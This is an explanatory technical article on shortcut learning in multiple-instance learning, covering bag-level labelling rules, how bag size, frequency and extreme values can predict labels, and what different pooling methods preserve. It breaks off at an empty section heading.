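# Shortcut learning from group labels: models that key on bag size, frequency or extreme values

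## Group labels, intended concepts and shortcuts

Some machine-learning models train on groups of items, with one label for each group and none for the items inside it. Digital pathology is the usual example. A scanned tissue slide is too large for current hardware to process in one piece, so software cuts it into small tiles. A slide can yield tens of thousands of them (*WSD-MIL*, 2025). The label, such as "cancer", comes from the pathologist's diagnosis and covers the whole slide, without identifying which tiles show the cancer. Marking every lesion by hand is slow and expensive, and *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* gives avoiding that work as the reason for training on reported diagnoses. However, the slide's label is ambiguous for individual tiles, because some contain nothing diagnostic when a tumour fills only a small part of the slide (*Decoding pathology*).

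The designer of such a model wants it to learn what cancer looks like, but training on group labels doesn't guarantee this. If the cancer slides in the training data happen to be larger than the healthy ones, the number of tiles predicts the label. The share of tiles with some harmless kind of tissue might predict it too, as might the value of the most unusual tile. Relying on such a statistic is a shortcut if it doesn't follow the rule that is supposed to connect a group's label to its members, and more than one such rule is possible.

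### The standard rule

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) is learning from labelled groups of unlabelled items. Each item is called an *instance*, and each group is called a *bag*. The order of the instances in a bag does not matter, and a bag may contain duplicates. The number of instances, n, is the *bag size*, which can vary between bags. For example, *Enabling large-scale screening of Barrett's esophagus using weakly supervised deep learning* describes a system that looks for a change in the lining of the gullet, in which the number of tiles can vary from slide to slide.

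Most work on slides assumes what the field calls the standard rule. Every instance has a hidden label of its own, and a bag is positive if and only if it contains at least one positive instance. Writing 1 for positive and 0 for negative, with Y for the bag's label and y₁ to yₙ for the hidden labels, the rule is

$$Y = \max(y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n)$$

An instance that makes its bag positive is a *witness*, and one that should not influence the label is a *background instance*. *Domain Adaptation Without the Compute Burden for Efficient Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2026) states the same rule for slides and describes MIL as the default approach to slide-level tasks.

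Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, explain the rule with keychains. A keychain is useful if at least one of its keys opens a particular locked door. The learner is told which keychains in a collection are useful and has to predict whether new ones are, but is never told which key opens the door. The number of keys doesn't matter under this rule, so a keychain with sixty keys is useless if none of them fits.

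The lock-and-key picture goes back to the paper that named the field, *Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997). They wanted to predict whether a molecule would bind to a pocket in a much larger molecule. Binding depends on shape, and a molecule can take many shapes because its internal bonds rotate. One shape, or a few, may fit the pocket while the rest do not. However, the measurement was of the molecule as a whole, with people judging whether it smelled of musk. The paper describes each low-energy shape by 166 numbers, most of them distances from a central point to the molecule's surface. Ordinary supervised learning expects one such list per object, but a flexible molecule has many, and nothing indicates which one explains the smell.

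Bag size in this problem depends on the molecule's chemistry. Dietterich and colleagues estimate that a molecule with r rotatable bonds has on the order of 3ʳ locally stable shapes, only a fraction of which are low enough in energy to matter. Bag size alone therefore carries some information about the molecule.

### Why the two labels are not interchangeable

If a molecule is inactive, none of its shapes binds, so the bag label determines the hidden label of every instance. If a molecule is active, we know only that at least one shape binds. A bag of ten instances has 1,024 possible assignments of hidden labels, of which one is consistent with a negative bag label and the other 1,023 with a positive label.

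In most classification problems, the names of the two classes can be swapped freely, but here swapping them changes the problem. If "healthy" became the positive label and the rule stayed the same, one healthy tile would make a slide healthy. To keep the original meaning, the formula would need a minimum instead of a maximum, so that a slide is healthy only if all its tiles are.

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, point out that the default label is negative and only the presence of a witness may change it. A model that calls a slide cancerous because some unrelated kind of tissue is missing violates this rule, even if its answers are right. Adding background instances to a positive bag can therefore never make the bag negative. This matters in malware detection, where an attacker may pad a malicious file with harmless content to evade a detector. Raff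 and Holt note that this trick does not work on a detector that follows the rule.

### When counting is the task

The standard rule does not fit every problem. Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer (2003), in *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems*, placed it in a hierarchy with three more general rules. In the table, C is the set of required kinds of instance, and Δ(X, c) is the number of instances of kind c in the bag X. The photographic examples come from Foulds and Frank, and the other two come from Weidmann and colleagues.

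| Rule | Bag X is positive if and only if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Δ(X, c) ≥ 1 for one required kind c | A photograph shows a waterfall if at least one segment of it does |
| Presence-based | Δ(X, c) ≥ 1 for every c in C | A beach scene needs a segment of sand and a segment of water |
| Threshold-based | Δ(X, cᵢ) ≥ tᵢ for every cᵢ in C | A door has several locks of each type, and every lock needs its own key at the same moment |
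| Count-based | tᵢ ≤ Δ(X, cᵢ) ≤ zᵢ for every cᵢ in C | A company has a good day if each department gets neither too few orders nor too many |

Each rule is a special case of the one below it. The threshold-based rule is the count-based rule with the upper limits zᵢ set higher than any possible count, the presence-based rule is the threshold-based rule with every tᵢ set to 1, and the standard rule is the presence-based rule with only one kind in C. The *two-concept rule* is the presence-based rule with two required kinds, as in the beach example. A *count rule* is the count-based rule with a single kind, so a bag is positive if the number of instances of that kind lies in a given range.

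Under the rules further down the table, the learner loses its best source of information. Under the standard rule, every instance in a negative bag is certain to be negative. In the beach example, a desert photograph is a negative bag but is full of sand, one of the two things a beach requires. Weidmann and colleagues conclude that learners built on the standard rule must fail on the general rules, because they search for instances that never occur in negative bags.

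The same distinction determines whether a model is wrong to count. If the standard rule holds, a slide with one tumour tile has the same label as a slide with four hundred, so a model whose answer depends on the number is using irrelevant information. Under a count rule, the number determines the label. *Learning from Majority Label* (2025) studies bags that take the label of their most common class, so a learner must use frequency to succeed. It also mentions severity grading, where the worst instance typically sets the grade of the whole bag. A model is then right to rely on an extreme value, provided that value reflects severity itself and not something that merely accompanies it.

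Even when the task is counting, bag size may be the wrong thing to count. Duplicating every instance in a majority-labelled bag doubles its size but doesn't change its label. The company in the table can have an ordinary total of orders on a day when one department is overloaded and another has nothing to do.

All this assumes that someone has stated the rule. Foulds and Frank complain that researchers often abandon the standard rule without saying what they assume instead. Without a stated rule, it is hard to say whether a model that counts instances has gone wrong.

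### What makes a rule a shortcut

The *intended concept* is the property that the task's designer means the label to stand for. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. In the paper's account, some rules that fit the training data fail on new data from the same distribution because they have overfitted. Of the rules that fit both, only the intended one keeps working as intended when the distribution changes, and the others are shortcuts. A held-out test set drawn at random from the same data therefore reveals overfitting but cannot reveal a shortcut.

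Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which each image shows a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars always sit in two of the corners and the moons in the other two, and the moons are smaller. A model could therefore classify these images equally well by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels. Counting pixels would fail on images with objects of random size. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the observer, though people generally expect shape. With bags, the designer can often write down the intended rule, such as "at least one tumour tile".

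*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) broadly accepts this definition but considers it insufficient. It defines a correlation between an input feature and the target as spurious if the feature is not relevant to the task, however strong the correlation is. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, which training often encourages because the spurious feature is easier to learn.

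The two definitions could disagree about a model that relies on bag size when bag size always tracks the label. The model's rule is a shortcut under the 2024 definition but not under the 2020 one, because it never fails. For group labels, a workable definition combines the two. A shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the label on the benchmark but is not the intended concept, and that fails when the rule and the concept give different answers.

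How easily a shortcut can be separated from the intended concept depends on where the correlation between them came from. If surgeons removed more tissue when they suspected cancer, cancer slides would be larger in every hospital, and the correlation would be *world-induced*, in the terms of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. If most of the cancer slides instead came from one hospital that happens to take large samples, the correlation would be *sampling-induced*, and slides from other hospitals could expose it quickly.

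### AUC

Much of the evidence on shortcuts is reported as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a random positive bag a higher score than a random negative one. For example, three cancer slides have 900, 700 and 400 tiles, and two healthy slides have 500 and 300. A *size-only baseline*, a classifier that uses only the size of each bag, here scores larger slides higher. It correctly ranks five of the six pairs of one cancer slide and one healthy slide, and its only mistake is to score the 400-tile cancer slide below the 500-tile healthy slide. Its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83, which is fairly high for a classifier that uses no information about how the tissue looks.

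Suppose a second hospital has cancer slides of 500 and 300 tiles and healthy slides of 900, 700 and 400. The same baseline now ranks only one of the six cancer-healthy pairs correctly, an AUC of about 0.17. Random guessing gives 0.5, so a result this far below it means the classifier relies on a real regularity from the first hospital that is reversed at the second. Raff and Holt base their criterion for failure on this reversal. A model has learned the wrong rule if it scores above 0.5 on data like its training data and below 0.5 after a change that leaves the true rule untouched.

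### Right label, wrong instance

This form of AUC scores only the predictions for whole bags, so a model can get a bag right without finding anything in it. For example, suppose a cancer slide has a thousand tiles, three of which show tumour. One model picks out a tumour tile, another picks out a fold in the tissue, and a third uses the size of the slide without picking out any tile. All three classify the slide as cancer and get full credit, but only the first has found a witness.

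On negative bags the discrepancy is reversed. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) describes a classifier that mislabels 1% of the instances in each negative bag. It labels 99% of the negative instances correctly but gets every negative bag wrong, because a single false positive makes a bag positive. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2014) add in *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* that unequal bag sizes widen the gap between bag accuracy and instance accuracy, since a bag of fifty instances counts as much as a bag of fifty thousand in the first but far less in the second. The best bag classifier is therefore often not the best instance classifier, and they advise caution with instance labels from a model trained on bags.

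Training on bag labels can itself leave a model poor at finding instances. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) attributes this to a training objective based mainly on bag results, which can leave the harder positive instances unrecognised. The standard rule helps explain why, since once an obvious tumour tile has made the slide positive, the faint ones cannot change the label. A model with this weakness may have learned the intended concept but apply it only to clear cases, so missing the faint tiles does not necessarily mean it has taken a shortcut.

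Users commonly want a model both to classify the bag and to identify the instances that determine its label. *SLAM-AGS* (2025), on the analysis of cell samples, describes the goal as most often to classify the slide and identify the key patches. Dietterich and colleagues wanted to identify the instances from the start, since a chemist who knows which shape binds can design a better drug. An evaluation can score the two tasks separately. *milearn* (2025), a software package for MIL, does this with bags of handwritten digits, where a bag is positive if it contains, for example, a 3, and the model has to predict the label and identify the 3. This requires benchmarks with known instance labels, which the 2016 survey *Multiple Instance Learning* describes as scarce.

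## How size, frequency and extreme values come to predict a group's label

Bag size can predict the label even when the labeling rule does not use size. Under the standard rule, a bag is positive if it contains at least one witness. Each additional instance is another chance of a witness, so larger bags are positive more often.

### Size through the rule itself

Suppose each instance is a witness with probability p, independently of the others. A single instance fails to be a witness with probability 1 − p, and all n instances fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the bag is positive, so

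$$P(\text{positive}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each instance is independently positive with probability p = 0.01, and a bag is positive when it contains at least one positive instance, then a bag of 10 has about a 10% chance of being positive. A bag of 100 has about a 63% chance, and a bag of 1,000 is almost always positive. If half the bags in a dataset have 10 instances and half have 100, 87% of the positive bags are large, compared with 29% of the negative ones. A baseline that uses only bag size gets an AUC of 0.79 on this dataset, even with no errors in data collection.

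Cancer surgeons use the same formula. When they remove a pancreatic tumour, they also take out nearby lymph nodes, which a pathologist examines. The patient is "node-positive" if at least one node contains cancer, so each patient is a bag of nodes labelled by the standard rule. *Lymph node examination and survival in resected pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (Goess, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 466 such operations in Munich and Lyon. The share of node-positive patients was 56% when pathologists had examined fewer than 10 nodes, 66% for 10 to 19 nodes, and 79% for both 20 to 29 nodes and 30 or more. The number of nodes examined did not correlate with tumour size, which counts against the idea that patients with worse tumours had more nodes taken out.

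The levelling off at 79% does not fit the formula. With p = 0.09, the median ratio of positive to examined nodes, the formula gives 91% for a patient with 25 nodes. The formula uses one value of p for everybody, but in some patients the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes at all, so examining more nodes cannot make these patients positive. Whenever p varies between bags, fewer large bags are positive than the formula gives for the average p.

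The relation between the number of nodes examined and node positivity nearly disappears in colon cancer. *Association between lymph node evaluation for colon cancer and node positivity* (2011) covers 86,394 American patients. Between 1988–1990 and 2006–2008, the share of patients with at least 12 examined nodes rose from 35% to 74%, but the share with positive nodes rose only from 40% to 42%. After adjustment, the odds of being node-positive were 1.11 times as high with 30 to 39 nodes as with 1 to 8. Under the formula, even a p of 0.01 would make the odds about eight times as high for 35 nodes as for 5. The extra nodes evidently weren't equal and independent chances of finding cancer. Perhaps pathologists find the most suspicious nodes first, so further searching adds little.

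Duplicates show the same limitation. Copying each of ten instances ten times produces a bag of 100, but its chance of being positive is still 10%. Cutting a slide into heavily overlapping tiles has much the same effect. The chance of a positive label depends on the number of independent instances, which bag size measures only roughly.

### Size through collection

Positive bags can also be larger because of how people gathered the data. Statisticians call this *informative cluster size*, where a cluster is a group of related observations. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) defines it as an association between the number of members in a cluster and a member's outcome, given that member's known characteristics. *An Association Test for Ordinal Outcomes in Clustered Data* (Wickrama Senevirathne and Dutta, 2026)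 gives the example of cancer patients who visit a clinic repeatedly. The number of visits can indicate how severe the disease is, even though the visits don't cause it.

The effect can be large in hospital records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care with the anaesthetists' rating of their general health, in which class 1 is healthy and class 4 is severely ill. Class 4 patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. Someone could therefore pick out many of the sickest patients by counting the entries, without reading the results.

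Some current medical models receive such counts as part of their input. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences, on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 cancer patients. It predicts which complications doctors will record in the next two years. Its input is an ordered sequence instead of a bag, with one entry for each day the patient had a test within a window of 10 to 30 days, so its length reflects how often doctors ordered tests.

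Tests shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the investigation that led to it, so Lübberstedt and colleagues repeated the evaluation, excluding complications recorded soon after the window. With a 90-day gap, the AUC was unchanged for predicting death and fell by 0.03 to 0.06 for the other seven groups of outcomes. The model therefore does more than detect an investigation in progress. But very ill patients may have frequent tests for months, so the number of tests could still contribute to the predictions despite the gap.

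If p is the same for all bags, the standard rule can only make larger bags positive more often. But how the data is collected can make them either more or less likely to be positive. For example, a clinic might take small needle samples from suspicious lumps and larger pieces of tissue in routine operations, so its cancer slides would be the smaller ones.

When larger bags tend to be positive, we can't tell from the strength of the relation where it came from. Suppose 80% of a hospital's cancer slides are large and 20% of its healthy slides are. A baseline that uses only size gets an AUC of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.79 that the standard rule alone produced.

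### Frequency

A kind of item can be more common in positive bags without determining the label. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* gives the example of bear photographs, which are more likely to show nature than cocktail photographs are. Counting forest segments is therefore a good way to guess whether a photograph shows a bear, even though the forest doesn't make it a picture of one.

A moderate difference in frequency becomes a very strong signal in a large bag. Suppose each background segment shows forest with probability 0.6 in bear photographs and 0.3 in the others. If every photograph has ten background segments, the rule "bear if at least five show forest" correctly classifies 83% of the bear photographs and 85% of the others. With 100 background segments, a threshold of 45 correctly classifies more than 99% of both. The background is then almost conclusive evidence of the label,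 even though the bear may still occupy only one segment and so provide no more evidence than before.

These figures are too optimistic because they are for independent segments. Cheplygina and colleagues point out that neighbouring objects in images are usually highly correlated, so a hundred segments of the same forest provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

### Extreme values and false alarms

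The largest value in a bag tends to be higher when the bag has more instances, even if none of them is unusual. Suppose a model gives every instance a score, and the scores of background instances independently follow a standard normal distribution. The largest of n scores is below some level t only if all n scores are, which has probability Φ(t)ⁿ, where Φ(t) is the probability that one score is below t. Since Φ(t) is less than 1, this probability shrinks as n grows, so a larger bag is more likely to contain a score above t.

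| Bag size | Average largest score | Chance of at least one false alarm, at 0.1% per instance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63.2% |

The largest score in a bag is a good indicator of the bag's size. If one bag has 100 background instances and another has 10, the highest of the 110 scores is equally likely to belong to any instance, so it is in the larger bag with probability 100/110. Ranking bags by their largest score therefore distinguishes bags of 100 from bags of 10 with an AUC of 0.91. This holds for any continuous score distribution, provided the scores are drawn from it independently.

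Suppose that the large slides in the hospital example have 100 tiles and the small ones 10. Even if the scores were random numbers, the largest score would separate cancer slides from healthy ones with an AUC of about 0.75. The average score would not separate them, since its expected value is zero at any size. The choice of pooling therefore affects which of these statistics a model can exploit.

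The last column of the table shows what this means for a detector. A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of background instances will still flag at least one instance in a clean bag of 1,000 with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Under the standard rule, one flagged instance makes the whole bag positive. *Controlling False Positives in Multiple Instance Learning* (Delgado, 2025) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ for a bag of n instances and a false-alarm rate of q. Its example of 100 instances at a rate of 1% also gives about 63%, because both cases have one expected false alarm per bag. To wrongly flag no more than 5% of clean bags of 1,000, a detector would have to flag at most about one in 19,500 background instances. Delgado instead proposes requiring several flagged instances before the bag counts as positive.

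*Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) points out that networks that score a bag by its highest instance score have the same weakness.

False alarms also make a detector look better than it is on positive bags. Suppose a positive bag of 1,000 contains one witness, and the detector misses it. About 63% of the time, the detector still flags at least one of the other 999 instances, so the bag counts as correctly classified. Cheplygina and colleagues mention this as one reason a missed witness reduces bag accuracy less than a false alarm does. A detector that cannot recognise witnesses would therefore find most large positive bags but almost none of the small ones.

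### When size is legitimate evidence

If larger bags are positive more often because they contain more chances of a witness, a classifier that ignores size may be throwing away information. The best possible bag classifier would use it. Cheplygina and colleagues give a standard way of combining judgements about instances, called *noisy-OR*. If pᵢ is the probability that instance i is a witness, judged from its own features, then

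$$P(\text{positive}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If a model recognises witnesses perfectly, every pᵢ is 0 or 1 and bag size makes no further difference. A model that cannot tell instances apart has to give them all the same probability. If that probability is 0.01, noisy-OR reduces to the formula for size, and the best guess is "negative" for bags of up to 68 instances and "positive" for larger ones. Most models are somewhere in between. It is reasonable for them to give a slide with a thousand faintly suspicious tiles a higher probability of being positive than a slide with ten, at least if the tiles are roughly independent.

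Bag size is real evidence under the relation a model learned in training, but using it the same way becomes a shortcut when that relation is different at deployment. Suppose a hospital starts cutting its slides into tiles half as wide, so that a slide of 25 tiles becomes a slide of 100. The tissue is the same, so its chance of containing cancer is still the 22% that the old relation gave for 25 tiles. A model that applies the old relation to 100 tiles puts the chance at 63%.

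Size also cannot replace the intended concept when the user needs to know which instance matters, because even a perfectly calibrated probability based on size does not identify that instance.

Whether size is evidence for or against a positive label can depend on what the label means. In the lymph-node example, if the label means "the pathologist found cancer in a node", examining more nodes makes a positive label more likely. But if it means "the cancer has spread to the nodes" and the pathologist has found none, a larger number of clear nodes makes it less likely that the cancer has spread. Suppose the cancer has spread in 79% of patients, and each of their nodes is affected with probability 0.09. The chance that it has spread is still 64% after 8 clear nodes, but 18% after 30. A size-only model trained on the pathologist's findings would wrongly rank the patient with 30 clear nodes above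 the patient with 8.

### Several rules that fit the same labels

Bag labels alone may not determine which rule a model should learn. In the following made-up training set, every item has a colour and a value. The intended rule is the standard one, under which a bag is positive if it contains at least one witness, here a red item.

| Bag | Values of blue items | Values of red items | Size | Largest value | Label |
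|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8, −0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 2.4 | 1.1 | 6 | 2.4 | Positive |
| B | −1.3, −0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 2.2 | −0.4 | 7 | 2.2 | Positive |
| C | −1.0, −0.6, 0.0, 0.2, 1.5, 2.7 | 0.5, 0.8 | 8 | 2.7 | Positive |
| D | −0.3, 0.4, 1.2 | None | 3 | 1.2 | Negative |
| E | −1.1, −0.7, 0.2, 1.8 | None | 4 | 1.8 | Negative |
| F | −0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 1.6 | None | 5 | 1.6 | Negative |

The rules "at least one red item", "more than five items" and "largest value above 2" each classify all six bags correctly. In every positive bag the largest value belongs to a blue item, so anyone using the last rule to find the witness would pick the wrong item each time.

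One bag of a different sort could help distinguish the rules, but more bags of the same sort would not. A bag of three items, one of them red, with a largest value of 0.9 is positive under the intended rule and negative under the other two, so its label would eliminate both of them. A bag of nine blue items with a largest value of 1.6 would be positive only under the size rule, and a bag of four blue items with a largest value of 2.5 would be positive only under the extreme-value rule.

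The rules could agree on six bags by chance. Coin tosses would match all six labels once in 64 attempts on average. They would essentially never match a thousand labels, so if a rival rule predicts the labels of a large dataset about as well as the intended rule, there must be a systematic cause. Variation in bag size can be enough. If the values are standard normal draws, a bag of 10 has a value above 2 about 21% of the time and a bag of 100 about 90% of the time. The larger bag is also more likely to contain a red item. All three rules would then tend to agree, though not perfectly.

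Two rules can even assign the same label to every bag but different labels to some instances. *Multiple Instance Learning* shows two decision boundaries that classify all the bags correctly, only one of which also classifies all the instances correctly. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, describe an extreme case in which every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance. Every bag is then positive, so the labels provide no information about which instances are positive.

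### How much data larger bags require

One might expect that learning from bags of a thousand takes far more labelled bags than learning from bags of ten, since each label is spread over so many more candidates. Sabato and Tishby proved that the amount of data needed to learn to classify bags grows only logarithmically with bag size. Their measure is the VC-dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules in a given class can label in every possible way. The number of training examples needed depends on it. If the rules for single instances have VC-dimension d, and no bag has more than r instances, then the VC-dimension for bags is at most

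$$\max\{16,\; 2d\log_2(2er)\}$$

where e is about 2.718. With d = 10, the bound is about 182 for bags of up to 100 instances, 248 for 1,000 and 315 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in bag size adds the same amount.

The proof is a counting argument. A set of m bags, each with at most r instances, contains at most rm instances. Two instance rules that agree on all of these instances also agree on all the bags, so the bags cannot be labelled in more ways than the instances. A class with VC-dimension d can label rm instances in at most (erm/d)ᵈ ways, while labelling m bags in every possible way requires 2ᵐ labellings. As m increases, 2ᵐ soon exceeds (erm/d)ᵈ, and the value of m at which it does so grows only logarithmically with r.

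Sabato and Tishby also show that, for some classes of rules, including linear classifiers under the standard rule, the data needed must grow at least logarithmically with bag size. Even when bag size has no upper limit, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the average size.

The theorem's guarantee about bag labels does not protect against shortcuts. It applies to new bags from the same distribution as the training bags, and to a learner that already knows how instance labels determine bag labels. A learner restricted to the standard rule cannot adopt "more than five items", because no labelling of single instances is equivalent to it. It can adopt "largest value above 2", which is the standard rule with a witness defined as an item whose value is above 2. If red items and high values always occur in the same bags at the source of the data, a larger sample from that source will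 not eliminate either the red-item rule or the high-value rule.

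## What each way of pooling lets a model count

Many neural networks for bags are not restricted to the standard rule. They work in three steps, which *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) describes. First, a function f turns each instance into a list of numbers, its *embedding* h. *Pooling* then combines the n embeddings into one summary z, of the same length for every bag. Finally, a function g turns z into a score for the bag. Training adjusts f and g together. In some simpler models, f gives each instance a single score and pooling turns these scores directly into the bag's score, so there is no g.

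Ilse and colleagues describe the pooled summary z as independent of the number of instances, which is true of its length but not necessarily of its contents. Since g receives only z, a model can use bag size, frequency or extreme values only if pooling preserves them.

Three small bags show the differences. They contain two kinds of instance, a and b, which f encodes as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The bags {a, b} and {a, a, b, b} have the same proportions but different sizes, while {a, a, b} has a larger share of a.

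| Pooling | {a, b} | {a, a, b} | {a, a, b, b} | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | Absolute counts |
| Mean | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.50, 0.50) | Proportions |
| Max | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Presence and extreme values |
| Noisy-OR, with witness probabilities of 0.1 for a and 0.3 for b | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | A total that grows with the count |
| Softmax attention, with b weighted three times as heavily as a | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.25, 0.75) | Weighted proportions |
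| Self-attention with equal weights, then max | (1.50, 1.50) | (1.67, 1.33) | (1.50, 1.50) | Presence and proportions |

### Sum

Sum pooling adds up the embeddings:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_k$$

If one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for every instance, that coordinate of the sum is the bag size. A single number can also record how many of each kind of instance a bag contains. For example, if bags have fewer than ten instances and f encodes a as 1, b as 10 and c as 100, a sum of 12 can only come from two a's and one b.

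Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved a general version of this. If the instances come from a countable collection, every order-independent function of a set has the form g(Σf(x)) for some f and g. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, extended the result to bags with duplicates, provided bag size has an upper limit. A sum-pooling model with flexible enough f and g can therefore represent the standard rule, a count rule or "more than five items" equally well, so the design doesn't rule out a shortcut.

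The theorem is weaker for continuous features, where Zaheer and colleagues proved it only for sets of one fixed size. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) gives a version for varying sizes, in which bags of up to p real numbers need a summary of p numbers. A slide can have tens of thousands of tiles, while a typical summary has a few hundred numbers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that sum pooling preserves everything about the slide, although a single coordinate is enough to preserve the number of tiles.

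Sum pooling works well when the task is to add things up. Zaheer and colleagues trained a model on groups of at most ten images of handwritten digits, each group labelled only with its total, and tested it on groups of up to 50. It generalised to the larger groups much better than networks that read the images as a sequence. At 50 images, its accuracy was close to what we would expect if it misread about 1% of single digits, which would make about 40% of the totals wrong (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

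Xu and colleagues compared summing with averaging in graph neural networks, where each node repeatedly pools the embeddings of its neighbours, so that the neighbours form a bag. In graphs from Reddit where every node had the same input feature, the number of neighbours was the only thing to learn from. Summing gave 92.4% accuracy on a two-class task, while averaging, which discards that number, gave exactly 50%.

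When Xu and colleagues gave the averaging model each node's number of neighbours as an input feature, it reached about 71%. Pooling that discards counts therefore does not stop a model from using them if the instances' own features encode them. For example, if each tile's features include its coordinates on the slide, the largest coordinates show roughly how big the slide is.

### Mean

Mean pooling divides the sum by the bag size:

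$$\mathbf{z} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_k$$

Xu and colleagues proved that, with a suitable f, two bags have the same mean if and only if they contain every kind of instance in the same proportions. Mean pooling therefore cannot distinguish {a, b} from {a, a, b, b}, but it preserves the frequency of each kind. For example, g receives information about the share of forest segments in a photograph, whether or not the photograph shows a bear.

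Foulds and Frank describe the *collective assumption*, a labelling rule under which all instances contribute equally to the bag's label. Averaging suits this rule but conflicts with the standard one, under which a single tumour tile makes a slide positive, because one tile in a slide of 10,000 contributes only a ten-thousandth of the average.

The proof that bag size can't be recovered from the mean also depends on exact duplicates, which are rare in real data. Xu and colleagues note that the mean is as powerful as the sum when features are diverse and rarely repeat. If all instances in a bag are different, each makes up exactly 1/n of the bag, so a model that can work out one instance's share can also work out the bag's size.

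### How an average gives away the bag size

Averages of many instances vary less than averages of few, and this is enough for a network to estimate how many instances went into the average. Suppose a bag contains only background instances, and each of the d coordinates of an embedding is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Each coordinate of the mean then has an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1/n. The expected squared length of the mean is the sum of these d variances:

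$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[z_i^2] = \frac{d}{n}$$

With 512 coordinates, the squared length averages 51.2 for a bag of 10 and 5.12 for a bag of 100. The standard deviation is √(2d)/n, or 3.2 and 0.32 respectively, so the two sizes practically never overlap. The squared length separates even bags of 10 and 12 with an AUC of about 0.98. With only one coordinate, the AUC for 10 versus 100 would be about 0.8. Each extra coordinate is another independent measurement of bag size, so wide embeddings make the leak worse.

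A linear g can't exploit the leak. It adds up the coordinates with fixed weights, and for this background the result is symmetric around zero at every bag size, so its AUC for size is 0.5. A small nonlinear network can do much better. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so adding the ReLUs of zᵢ and −zᵢ gives the absolute value of zᵢ. This averages √(2/(πn)), or 0.25 for a bag of 10 and 0.08 for a bag of 100, so adding the absolute values over all the coordinates gives a good estimate of size.

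If the background is centred on a point other than the origin, g can subtract that point first. The mean's expected squared distance from that point is then the total variance of an instance divided by n. Correlated coordinates make the estimate noisier because they amount to fewer independent measurements. Instances can also be correlated. For example, copying every instance changes n but not the mean, so the length of the mean tracks the number of independent instances more closely than it tracks the bag size.

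The effect occurs in language data. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) found that the average of a sentence's word vectors encodes the sentence's length. The average vector got shorter as sentences grew longer, with the clearest trend among short sentences. This matches the formula, since d/n falls steeply when n is small and then flattens. The finding was surprising at the time, although the paper notes that the mathematics makes it expected in retrospect.

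### Max and noisy-OR

Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate separately:

$$z_m = \max_{k=1,\ldots,n} h_{km}$$

Adding a second copy of an instance to a bag cannot change the maximum. Xu and colleagues proved that, with a suitable f, two bags have the same maximum if and only if they contain the same distinct instances. Max pooling therefore suits the standard rule, which also depends only on which instances are present.

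Max pooling also leaks bag size, because larger bags tend to have higher maxima. The size of the leak depends on how many coordinates f produces. With a single noisy score, the maximum separates bags of 12 from bags of 10 with an AUC of only 0.55. With 512 independent standard normal coordinates, the average of the 512 maxima separates the same bags with an AUC of about 0.99. A linear g can compute this average, so max pooling of wide embeddings can expose bag size even to a model that could not extract it from a mean.

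Noisy-OR, 1 − Π(1 − pₖ), combines the probabilities that single instances are witnesses. Taking logarithms shows how it handles counts:

$$-\ln(1-P) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} -\ln(1-p_k)$$

The right-hand side is a sum of non-negative terms, so noisy-OR is a restricted form of sum pooling. Adding an instance can only raise the bag's probability or leave it unchanged. The count stops mattering only if one instance has a witness probability of exactly one, or if the added instances each have a witness probability of exactly zero.

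Ilse and colleagues mention *log-sum-exp*, a smooth approximation to the maximum, as another alternative. For n instances with the same score s, the logarithm of the summed exponentials is s + ln n, so this pooling also lets a model count instances unless the formula divides the sum by n before taking the logarithm.

### Softmax attention

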